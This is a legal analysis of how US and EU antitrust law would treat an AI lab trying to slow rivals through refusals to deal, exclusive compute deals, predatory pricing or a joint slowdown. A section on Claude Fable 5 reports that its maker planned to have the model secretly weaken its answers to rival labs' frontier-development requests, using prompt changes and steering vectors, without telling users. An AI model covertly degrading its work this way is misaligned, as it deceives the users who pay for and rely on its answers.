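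| Possible market | Largest share | Could it support a section 2 claim? |
|---|---|---|
| AI models for businesses | Anthropic, 40% | Probably not for monopolization; an attempt is arguable |
| The same market, counting only the three biggest labs | Anthropic, about 45% | Much the same |
| AI coding tools | Three tools with roughly a quarter each | No |
| Generative AI chatbots, as xAI defines them | OpenAI, at least 80% | Yes, if xAI proves the market and the share |

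These shares can change fast. OpenAI led the enterprise market, but within two years Anthropic and Google had overtaken or gained on it. A judge might doubt that such a lead gives a company lasting control over prices.

The three biggest labs together had almost 90% of the enterprise market. US courts generally reject shared monopoly claims, so if each lab independently refuses to serve its competitors, Lab B can't add their shares together to show monopoly power. It would need evidence that the labs had agreed to refuse.

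### Would one company end up with the whole market anyway?

Some scholars think AI tends towards monopoly even without exclusionary conduct. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that it has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering every customer's questions costs $5 billion. One company would spend $6 billion, but two would spend $7 billion between them because each has to train a model. Narechania and Sitaraman also expect a popular model to collect more user data, which improves it and attracts still more users.

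*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disagrees, arguing that the market can support several companies because training costs little compared with the revenue from a successful model. It also argues that followers can catch up cheaply. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million by late 2024. The paper cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months. It adds that user data matters less than it did, because labs now improve models mostly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

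When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, it charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text). That August, it charged $1.25 for a more capable model. This suggests that OpenAI lacked secure monopoly power, since a company with such power would have had little reason to cut its price by seven-eighths.

The argument protects Lab A less than it seems to. Goldstein and Salib accept that a leader can charge monopoly prices for tasks that no open-weight model can yet do, and Lab B's lawyers would try to define the market around those tasks. Goldstein and Salib also assume that competitors remain free to follow, but Lab A wants to stop them. If Lab A's directors have written that a year's lead will become permanent, Lab B can use that forecast to show a dangerous probability of monopoly.

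### Buying up chips and cloud capacity

Lab A might sign contracts that forbid chipmakers and cloud providers from serving Lab B. Exclusive contracts are common and often useful, since a guaranteed buyer can persuade a supplier to build a new factory. A court would ask how much of the supply the contracts close off to competitors, for how long, and whether competitors can get what they need elsewhere.

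The Alcoa case contains an unusually close precedent. Making aluminium takes enormous amounts of electricity, and Alcoa had obtained promises from power companies not to supply anyone else who wanted to make it. A 1912 court order struck down several of these promises. If Lab A had monopoly power, it would find it hard to defend similar promises from the owners of large data centres not to supply its rivals, because they would do nothing to improve Lab A's own supply.

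Lab A is much safer if it buys capacity and uses it. Buying chips only to leave them in a warehouse carries an intermediate risk. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill accused a larger competitor of bidding up the price of logs to drive it out of business. The Supreme Court required proof that the bidder had lost money on its finished lumber and was likely to earn the losses back later. Lab A would want the same demanding test applied to its chips, but idle chips don't produce anything to sell, so a judge might treat the hoarding simply as a way to exclude rivals.

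ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud for computing power. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, a federal judge in California refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Lab B, by contrast, would be suing as the competitor that the contracts shut out.

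### Cutting off a rival that uses the model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restrict the use of their services to build competing models. Brookings reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

US law rarely forces a company, even a monopolist, to supply a competitor. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon had given other phone companies poor access to its network. The Supreme Court rejected the monopolization claim, reasoning that forced sharing discourages investment and that judges are badly placed to set the price and terms.

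The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it seemed willing to lose sales in order to hurt a smaller competitor. In *Trinko*, the Court described this case as "at or near the outer boundary" of section 2.

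If Lab A had monopoly power, cutting off Lab B could look a lot like the Aspen case. Lab B's engineers have used the coding model for years and pay the normal price, so Lab A would be ending a profitable relationship. Lab A could answer with an ordinary business reason, either that Lab B was using the model to copy it or that Lab A needed the computing power for other customers.

Citing safety as the reason for refusing to deal with a rival could hurt Lab A's defense more than it helps. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court said that a refusal to deal is illegal only if it would be irrational apart from its effect on competition. If Lab A says it gave up Lab B's money purely to slow Lab B down, it comes close to admitting that its refusal was irrational in this sense.

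Lab B would also have to show that the refusal hurt competition. Brookings notes that developers can switch to another leading model or to a cheap Chinese one, so a refusal by one lab is much less effective. It suggests a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers, but says Congress is unlikely to pass one.

### Deception and physical interference

Lying to a competitor's developers is harder to defend than refusing to help them. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed how Microsoft had protected Windows, which had about 95% of its market. Microsoft feared Java, a programming language meant to let the same program run on any operating system. It gave developers Java tools and let them believe that their programs would run anywhere, when some features worked only on Windows. The court held that this deception was exclusionary,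 and Microsoft offered no competitive benefit to justify it.

Microsoft had also built its own version of Java, which was incompatible with the original but ran faster on Windows, and the court allowed that. Lab A may similarly make a product that works badly with Lab B's software if the design has real advantages, but it can't trick Lab B's engineers into relying on it.

Sabotage can be monopolization as well as a crime. In *Conwood v. United States Tobacco* (2002), United States Tobacco had about 77% of the market for moist snuff, a smokeless tobacco that shops sell from display racks. Its salespeople removed and threw away Conwood's racks, often without the shop's permission, and the company gave shops misleading sales information so that they would stock less of Conwood's product. A jury awarded Conwood $350 million, which became $1.05 billion after trebling, and a federal appeals court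 upheld the award.

The court acknowledged that isolated wrongs seldom harm competition enough to violate section 2, but United States Tobacco's conduct had been widespread and gone on for years. Lab A could therefore argue that one ruined training run is a matter for ordinary tort law. This argument is weaker when only a few labs compete and three months can decide who leads. If Lab B proved monopolization and the same $1.5 billion loss as in the earlier example, Lab A would owe three times that amount, or $4.5 billion, which is less than half of the $10 billion it might gain.

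### How Claude Fable 5 limited help with AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its model Claude Fable 5 would help competing labs, at first without telling the users affected. It had released the model to the public on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, in which Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Its examples were building the systems that feed data into a model's early training, connecting many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips.

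Fable 5 would not refuse such requests. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken its answers:

- altering the user's prompt
- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a small part of a model

Users would see the system switch to an older model for requests about biology or hacking, but they would see nothing for requests about AI development. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests".

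Researchers objected within hours. Besides Howard's and Ball's complaints about monopoly, Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the hidden withdrawal of access "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the model would become "a bit dumb" when Alzheimer's research involved AI. Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow research that conflicts with its maker's goals.

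Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust would have taken longer. Anthropic said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, with few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

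Anthropic kept the limits. According to its revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason and can choose to have an older model answer instead. Anthropic says it worries about speeding up other AI developers whose safeguards may be weaker. In a heading in the same document, it calls the original measures "competitive use safeguards", a phrase an opposing lawyer would show to a jury.

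### The hidden limits under section 2

Anthropic would probably have defeated a monopolization claim over the hidden limits, since it had about 40% of the enterprise market six months earlier. A lab with monopoly power would be in much more trouble. Lab B can switch to another model the same day if Lab A openly refuses to help, but if Lab A secretly gives worse answers, Lab B keeps paying for them and may blame its own engineers for the results. Secretly giving worse answers works only while the developers don't know about it, as with Microsoft's Java tools.

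Anthropic had some defences that Microsoft lacked. It published the policy, although deep inside a long document, and didn't tell users when the limits applied to them. It also had a product-related reason, since narrower limits would interrupt fewer legitimate customers. That might count as a competitive benefit, but a court would ask why the same reasoning hadn't led Anthropic to hide its limits on biology and hacking.

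The 0.03% figure is a weaker defence than it looks, because so few organizations build frontier models that a measure could hurt every competitor and still affect only a tiny share of traffic. A plaintiff would have to show that those competitors relied on the model and became less competitive because of the limits. That would be very difficult here, because Anthropic announced the change about a day after release.

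Lab A also faces risk under consumer-protection law. The FTC can act against deceptive practices under section 5 of the FTC Act without proving monopoly power, so it could challenge hidden limits at a lab of any size. Customers might sue for breach of contract if Lab A promised them its best model and secretly gave them less.

### The visible limits under section 2

Visible limits are a partial refusal to deal, and *Trinko* gives them strong protection. Fable 5 was new, and Anthropic had offered it to the public without limits on frontier development very briefly, if at all, so a competitor could hardly claim a long relationship like the one at Aspen. Competitors could still use Opus 4.8, which was already available. Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in his review on grounds of fairness. He calls the hidden version a serious mistake but says that Anthropic has "fully legitimate reasons" for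 not wanting anyone else to develop frontier models with Fable 5.

Lab A would run a greater legal risk if it sold a model without limits for years, became a monopolist, and then withdrew the model only from Lab B. It would be safer if it set limits at launch, applied them to every customer, and told people when they take effect. Neither approach would stop a well-funded competitor for long while other good models are available.

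### The cases already in court

xAI's lawsuit is the most direct test of whether a court will treat an AI lab as a monopolist. xAI and its sister company X Corp. sued in Texas in August 2025 over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. They alleged that the deal shut out other chatbots, and JURIST's *X targets Apple and OpenAI in antitrust lawsuit* reports that they asked for treble damages and a permanent injunction. Apple and OpenAI denied the claims and said the deal was never exclusive.

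In November 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025) reports that he gave no reasons, and CTV News' *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now* reports that he said the order was not a judgment on the merits. The order therefore gives other courts very little guidance on whether chatbots are a separate market.

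The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple on 14 September 2026 but kept those against OpenAI (Claims Journal, *Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI Resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple*, 2026). The court later refused to let OpenAI see the confidential settlement, finding it irrelevant to the remaining case (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Pittman had put the case on a four-week trial docket beginning 19 October 2026 (MLex, *X Corp. suit against Apple over anticompetitive agreements*, 2025). To win, the plaintiffs must show that they lost business because competition was restricted, not because people preferred ChatGPT.

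The government's case against Google gives a better idea of what a company could face if it lost. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he prohibited exclusive distribution deals, including deals for its Gemini AI app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google has appealed.

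A similar order could force Lab A to help the companies it had tried to stop, which would defeat the purpose of its plan. But Mehta's ruling on remedies came nearly five years after the government's complaint. Unless Lab B won a preliminary injunction, Lab A's one-year lead would be over long before such an order.

### Article 102 in the European Union

A lab too small to be a monopolist in the United States could still face a case in Europe. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. EU courts usually presume dominance at a market share of 50%, but they upheld a decision against British Airways when its share was just under 40%. The article also covers abuse by "one or more" companies, so several labs could be dominant together if they acted as one in the market.

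EU law also more readily requires a dominant company to deal with others. In a 2025 case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's highest court ruled that refusing to make the system work with another company's app could be an abuse. The app's maker did not have to prove that it couldn't do business without Android Auto, because Google had built the system for outside developers to use. Lab B could argue that Lab A built its developer service for outsiders too, although selling access to a model is not quite the same as making two products work together.

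The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year. A lab with $50 billion in revenue could owe $5 billion, on top of anything it owed in the United States. The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over its contracts with makers of Android phones, and a court later reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion.

The Digital Markets Act, a separate EU law, imposes duties on large platforms that the Commission has designated. The law covers virtual assistants, but the Commission has never designated one, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). A review published in April 2026 found no need to amend the law for AI.

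### Does a safety motive matter?

A sincere fear of catastrophe would probably not excuse conduct that otherwise counts as monopolization. In *Microsoft*, the appeals court said it looked at the effects of a monopolist's conduct, and considered intent only where it helped predict those effects. Lab A's intent would be good evidence of the likely effects, because its directors want Lab B to stop competing at the frontier.

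Safety can still count as a benefit if it makes Lab A's own product better. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple's restrictions on iPhone apps improved security, which some customers want in a phone. Lab A could similarly defend a rule that stops its model from helping anyone make a virus. It would have more trouble defending a rule that stops its model from helping Lab B make a better model, because the claimed benefit is that Lab B competes less, and a court can't easily count that as a benefit to competition.

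Lab A might reply that keeping Lab B's system off the market can't harm consumers if the system would kill them. This would be a strong argument if the danger were certain. But to accept it, the judge in an antitrust trial would have to decide that Lab B's model is too dangerous to build while Lab A's is safe enough to sell. The argument would be more believable if Lab A had also stopped its own frontier work, because it would then gain much less from Lab B's absence.

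In *Hilti v. Commission* (1991), a European court ruled against a dominant company that said it had excluded competitors' products for safety reasons. Hilti made nail guns for the building trade and tried to keep customers from using other companies' nails, which it said were dangerous. The court noted that Britain had product-safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had not asked those authorities to act. It said that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it considers them dangerous, whether or not it is right.

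## Can a lab lawfully price its rivals out of the market?

Lab A can usually cut its prices far enough to ruin Lab B without breaking federal antitrust law. A price cut breaks that law only if the new price is below cost and Lab A is likely to recoup its losses later by charging monopoly prices. A lab that wants to eliminate its rivals for safety reasons might never try to recoup its losses. Its legal risk would be greater in California and the European Union, where intent to eliminate a competitor can make the same prices illegal.

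### The federal test

The test for predatory pricing comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (1993). Liggett, which sold cheap generic cigarettes, accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own generics at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, trebled to $148.8 million, but the trial judge overrode the verdict and the Supreme Court agreed with him.

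The Court held that a plaintiff must first prove that the defendant's prices were below "an appropriate measure" of its costs. The plaintiff must then show a dangerous probability of recoupment. That requires evidence that the target would probably give in, and that prices would then stay high enough for long enough to repay the losses with interest. If new competitors can easily enter the market, a judge can dismiss the claim before trial.

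Courts are sceptical of predatory pricing claims largely because of *Matsushita Elec. Industrial Co. v. Zenith Radio*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court case. American television makers accused Japanese companies of underpricing them for about two decades to drive them out of business. Yet two American companies, RCA and Zenith, still had the largest market shares. The Court reasoned that a predator's losses are certain, while its gains depend on driving out competitors and then keeping new ones out. It concluded that such schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". It also worried that mistaken verdicts would discourage ordinary price cuts, which antitrust law is meant to encourage. Hemphill and Weiser, in *Bringing Reality to the Law of Predatory Pricing*, write that predatory pricing claims fell into disuse in the 25 years after *Brooke Group*.

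### Does training count as a cost?

The Supreme Court has never settled which costs count when deciding whether a price is below cost. Most lower federal courts use average variable cost or something close to it. Average variable cost covers only the costs that rise with each sale. For an AI lab, these are mainly the chip time and electricity needed to answer queries. Training costs the same however many people use the model, so a variable-cost test leaves it out.

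Suppose Lab A charges $2 per million tokens and sells a billion batches of that size a year. Each batch costs $1 to serve. Training costs another $2 billion a year, or $2 per batch, so Lab A's total cost is $3 per batch and it loses $1 billion a year. Under a variable-cost test, Lab A's price is twice its cost, so Lab B's claim fails. Under a total-cost test, the price is a third below cost, and Lab B can go on to argue about recoupment.

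Lab B would argue that training is a recurring cost, because a lab that stopped training new models would soon have nothing worth selling. This argument is strongest if Lab A trained a model especially for the price war, since it could have avoided that expense, and weaker if it only cut the price of an existing model. In *William Inglis v. ITT Continental Baking* (1981), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over prices between variable and total cost, but required the plaintiff to prove that the prices were predatory. A federal court in California might therefore count training costs.

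Even the cost of serving a query is arguable. Labs reserve computing power years ahead, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. If Lab A must pay for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, answering one more query on that chip costs little more than the electricity. Lab A's lawyers could then argue that its variable cost is well under $1.

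One of the Court's reasons for scepticism in *Matsushita* doesn't apply to this example. The Court assumed that a predator loses money on every sale, so its losses grow with its market share. Lab A earns $1 on each batch before training costs. If it won another 500 million batches a year from Lab B, its annual loss would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, while Lab B would have fewer customers to pay for its own training. A price war can therefore make more sense for an AI lab than for a television maker, even at a price that most courts would allow.

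### How long recoupment would take

Suppose Lab A keeps its price at $2 for two years and Lab B then gives up. With 10% annual interest, Lab A's losses come to $2.1 billion. Assume Lab A still sells a billion batches a year after it raises its price, because the customers it gains from Lab B replace those it loses to the higher price. A price of $3 would just cover its costs, so only the amount above $3 counts towards recoupment.

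| Later price per million tokens | Extra profit per year | Time needed to recoup |
|---|---|---|
| $3.50 | $0.5 billion | More than five years |
| $4 | $1 billion | About two and a half years |
| $5 | $2 billion | A little over a year |

Lab A probably wouldn't have that long. Goldstein and Salib estimate that followers are only about six months behind the best model. If a follower forced Lab A's price back from $4 to $3 after six months, Lab A would have recovered only $500 million.

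Followers would also have much lower costs. If training costs halve every eight months, as in an estimate Goldstein and Salib cite, a newcomer could match Lab A's original $2 billion model for $250 million by the end of the two-year price war. If it sold 250 million batches a year and had the same serving cost as Lab A, it could break even at $2 a batch. A cloud company could skip training, download an open-weight model and charge little more than the $1 a batch it costs to serve.

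Any other surviving labs would share the benefit of higher prices. Brown & Williamson had 11–12% of the cigarette market, so the Court calculated that the industry would have to earn about $9 in extra profits for the company to recover each $1 it lost. For a lab with 40% of its market, the figure would be $2.50. Recoupment is much more plausible if Lab A gets so far ahead that no rival can catch up, as its directors may hope.

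### If the lab never plans to charge monopoly prices

Lab A's directors might want Lab B to stop building frontier models but not want to charge more than $3 afterwards. Federal law might not forbid this attempt to eliminate a competitor. In *Brooke Group*, the Court said that even "an act of pure malice" against a competitor does not by itself violate the antitrust laws. If the predator never recoups its losses, its customers have only had a period of low prices.

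The Court once seemed to give intent more weight. In *Utah Pie v. Continental Baking* (1967), it let a jury verdict stand against three national companies that had sold frozen pies cheaply in Salt Lake City to drive out a local manufacturer. Many lawyers read that decision as allowing liability for hostile intent or falling prices alone, but the Court rejected that reading in *Brooke Group*.

Still, a promise not to raise prices wouldn't fully protect Lab A. The test depends on what is likely to happen in the market, and the directors could change their minds or lose their seats. Long-term contracts that cap customers' prices would be better evidence than a mission statement.

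Lab A might also recoup its losses without raising its price above $3. If it slowed development once Lab B had gone, and cut its annual training budget from $2 billion to $1 billion, it would earn an extra $1 billion a year. Lab B could argue that customers were paying the same price for worse models than competition would have given them. This argument might fail, because courts usually look for recoupment in higher prices, but it fits a safety-minded lab unusually well because slowing down is the purpose of its plan.

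### Bidding up chips, power and salaries

Lab A could instead try to keep chips, electricity and researchers from Lab B by paying more for them. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same two-part test to this tactic in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber* (2007). Weyerhaeuser, a sawmill operator, was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in its region. The trial judge had told jurors that they could find Weyerhaeuser liable if it paid more than necessary for logs so that its competitor would not get them. The jury awarded $26 million, which trebling raised to about $79 million.

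The Court set the judgment aside because that instruction was too loose. In an overbidding case, the bidder has to recoup its losses through monopsony power, a dominant buyer's power to force down the prices it pays.

If Lab A drove out Lab B by outbidding it for chips or electricity, it would struggle to recover the money by paying less later, because cloud companies would still want the chips, and factories and households would still want the electricity. Lab A could more plausibly recover its money on researchers, because few companies employ people who can train frontier models. If Lab B closed, Lab A might eventually pay researchers less. But they could move to Google or start their own company, so Lab A could probably triple their salaries without breaking federal antitrust law.

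### California's rule against harmful intent

California's Unfair Practices Act forbids selling below cost "for the purpose of injuring competitors or destroying competition". The California Court of Appeal's *Bay Guardian v. New Times Media* (2010) concerned two free San Francisco newspapers that competed for advertising. After New Times bought the *SF Weekly*, an executive told staff he wanted the *Weekly* to be the only game in town. The paper's salespeople knew they could sell advertising below cost and the parent company would cover the losses. According to the *Bay Guardian*'s expert, an inch of advertising space cost the *Weekly* about $29 in 2007 and sold for about $20.

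A jury awarded the *Guardian* almost $16 million. New Times argued on appeal that the *Weekly* could never have recovered its losses, because it had too little market power and too much competition from the internet. The court held that this didn't matter, because California's law targets the seller's purpose and the legislature had wanted to protect small businesses as well as consumers.

The *Guardian*'s claim rested on average total cost, according to Mondaq's *California Continues to March to a Different Drummer*. That measure would probably include training, so Lab A's price of $2 would be below its cost of $3. The safety motive that might keep Lab A outside the federal rule would then increase its legal risk under the Act. If the directors wrote that they were cutting prices to make Lab B give up, they would have recorded the purpose that the Act forbids. They could say they wanted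 to prevent a catastrophe and had nothing against Lab B, but they meant to prevent it by injuring Lab B.

Lab A would be safer if it cut prices to win customers. In *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Co.* (1999), a company had sold mobile phones at a loss to attract subscribers to its phone service. The California Supreme Court held that below-cost sales violate the Act only if the seller wants to injure competitors, and that knowing they will suffer is not enough. However, if the sales do injure a competitor, the court presumes that the seller wanted this, and the seller has to rebut the presumption. The Act also allows below-cost sales made to meet competition.

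Lab B would still need good evidence of Lab A's costs. In the California Court of Appeal's *San Francisco Print Media Co. v. The Hearst Corp.*, the *San Francisco Examiner* lost a similar claim against the *San Francisco Chronicle* because the trial court had excluded its expert's opinion on costs. If Lab B won, it could recover treble damages, and the Act also provides for criminal penalties.

### The European Union's rule for dominant companies

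EU law also considers intent, but only if the company is dominant. In *AKZO v. Commission* (1991), a large chemicals company had cut its prices for flour additives to punish a small competitor for expanding into another market. The EU's highest court ruled that prices below average variable cost are presumed abusive, and that prices between average variable cost and average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. A $2 price would fall in that range, so if Lab A were dominant, the case would depend on whether it had such a plan.

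The same court ruled in *France Télécom v. Commission* (2009) that the European Commission does not have to prove recoupment. France Télécom's subsidiary Wanadoo had sold broadband below cost to capture a growing market, and the Commission had fined it €10.35 million. A dominant lab could therefore break EU law even if open-weight models kept it from charging high prices later.

### The price war of 2026

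The evidence mostly suggests that ordinary competition drove the sharp fall in AI prices in 2026. OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. Woolf notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) that without the cut, Luna would have lost to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison of quality and cost. According to IT之家's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), OpenAI also made a mid-range model cheaper than Moonshot's Kimi K3, but didn't lower the price of its flagship.

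DeepSeek's prices look closer to the legal limit. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) reports that DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in late May. The state-run Chinese newspaper quotes an unnamed industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone. If so, they may not cover the cost of the chips, and could be below even variable cost.

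Large losses don't prove that a lab is selling below cost. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion. But Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because the company's rising share price forced it to revalue some notes. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI's finances are more suggestive of below-cost pricing. In March, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reported a projection that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026, and said that labs were effectively losing money on complex queries and heavily subsidizing cheap subscriptions. A plaintiff would want to know which products lost money before training costs, because spending on future models is weak evidence of what it costs to serve today's.

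Axios quoted the head of the AI company Writer predicting that the labs would raise prices after going public "because they have to". Raising prices to cover costs is not recoupment, though, and competition may keep the labs from raising them further. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes how Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot released cheaper competing models within eight days in July. It suggests there may eventually be six or more frontier developers instead of two or three.

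### Rivals that can afford to lose money

A price war works best against a rival that depends on impatient investors, as Lab B might. In October, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to show Wall Street that they had sustainable businesses before going public.

Google doesn't have that problem. Its annual revenue is over $400 billion, so it could cover a $1 billion loss with about a day's revenue. Its wealth would also help Lab A in a federal lawsuit, because a court has to ask whether the target would probably give in. If Google could easily outlast Lab A, recoupment would be unlikely and Lab A's low prices would probably be lawful, but they wouldn't stop Google.

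Lab C would be even harder to stop if its government wanted frontier AI for military or political reasons and was willing to pay for it. Lab A could take all of Lab C's American customers without reducing that funding. If Lab C gave its models away, Lab A couldn't undercut it.

A price war could even speed up the race. Axios reports that AI use is surging as prices fall and that companies are spending more on AI overall. If Lab A drove out Lab B, some of that spending would go to Google and Lab C.

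## May competing labs agree to slow down together?

Each lab may slow down on its own, but an agreement among competitors to develop or release models more slowly probably violates US antitrust law, even if everyone believes their motives are good. Labs have much more freedom to test one another's models, share warnings and write safety standards together. Firm promises and penalties for cheating would make a coordinated slowdown effective, but they would also be the best evidence against it in court.

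### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Unlike section 2, it applies to companies without monopoly power, but it requires at least two parties. If Lab A stops training for six months because its directors are frightened, it has made no agreement with another party, so section 1 doesn't apply.

Section 1 usually still doesn't apply if Lab B notices and stops too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company had its own reasons not to expand. A plaintiff has to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

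However, companies can make an agreement without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to require cheaper cinemas to charge a minimum ticket price. The distributors largely complied. The Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another, because each knew the plan needed the others' cooperation and took part.

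This makes conditional promises risky. Felstead quotes an Anthropic essay saying the company expects it would slow down or pause "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so". By itself, that is only a prediction of what Anthropic would do, but it looks more like an offer if another lab publicly accepts the condition and both then stop.

The FTC can even act against an offer that nobody accepts. In 2006 it accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting collusion, and Valassis settled. The accusation was based on its chief executive telling stock analysts the terms on which the company would end a price war with its main competitor.

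### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition, the defendant can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much. But some agreements are per se illegal, including price fixing and, ordinarily, agreements between competitors to limit output.

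The labs would argue that a slowdown doesn't limit output, since they would improve their models more slowly but could still sell as much access to existing ones as customers wanted. This might persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but authorities have challenged agreements to slow technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce smog. The carmakers settled without admitting to a conspiracy.

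The European Union's equivalent of section 1, Article 101, mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", which are looser than agreements, so public signals between labs may be riskier in Europe.

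Unlike the carmakers, who held back a safety feature, the labs would be holding back a hazard. That difference matters morally, but in both cases competitors agree on how fast their products will improve.

### Why safety is a weak justification

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

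The labs make a very similar argument, that racing makes them careless. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for an industry. But he sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not the labs' customers.

An engineer's client wants the bridge to stand, but someone who pays for a chatbot bears almost none of the risk that the next model escapes, so competition for subscribers gives labs little reason to reduce that risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but the Supreme Court said in 1978 that such arguments should be made to Congress.

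Courts have sometimes been more receptive to a social purpose. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Ivy League universities and MIT had agreed not to compete for talented students by offering them larger scholarships. A federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider more carefully whether this helped poorer students attend. Labs could cite the case, but a narrower agreement would be easier to defend. If they agreed only on a common test for dangerous abilities and published the results, customers could compare models more easily and the labs would still compete to improve them.

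### Why labs may not police the industry by boycott

If the labs signed a safety pledge and agreed not to deal with any cloud company that serves a lab outside it, their agreement would closely resemble the one in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). Dress designers wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, although copying was generally legal. They agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies, sent inspectors into shops and fined members who broke the rules. The Supreme Court condemned the scheme partly because the Guild had made itself a private government for the trade. It added that the boycott would have broken the law even if copying the designs had been illegal.

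Labs that asked data centres to serve only developers with a safety certificate could still face a lawsuit much like *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). In that case, a heater maker alleged that a gas industry association had unfairly denied its product a seal of approval, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for it. The Court let the claim go ahead.

Competitors also may not agree to withhold their services until the government does what they want. *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people for as little as $20 an hour. They stopped taking new cases to demand higher pay, and the city soon gave in. The Supreme Court held the boycott per se illegal, although better pay might well have meant better lawyers for the poor.

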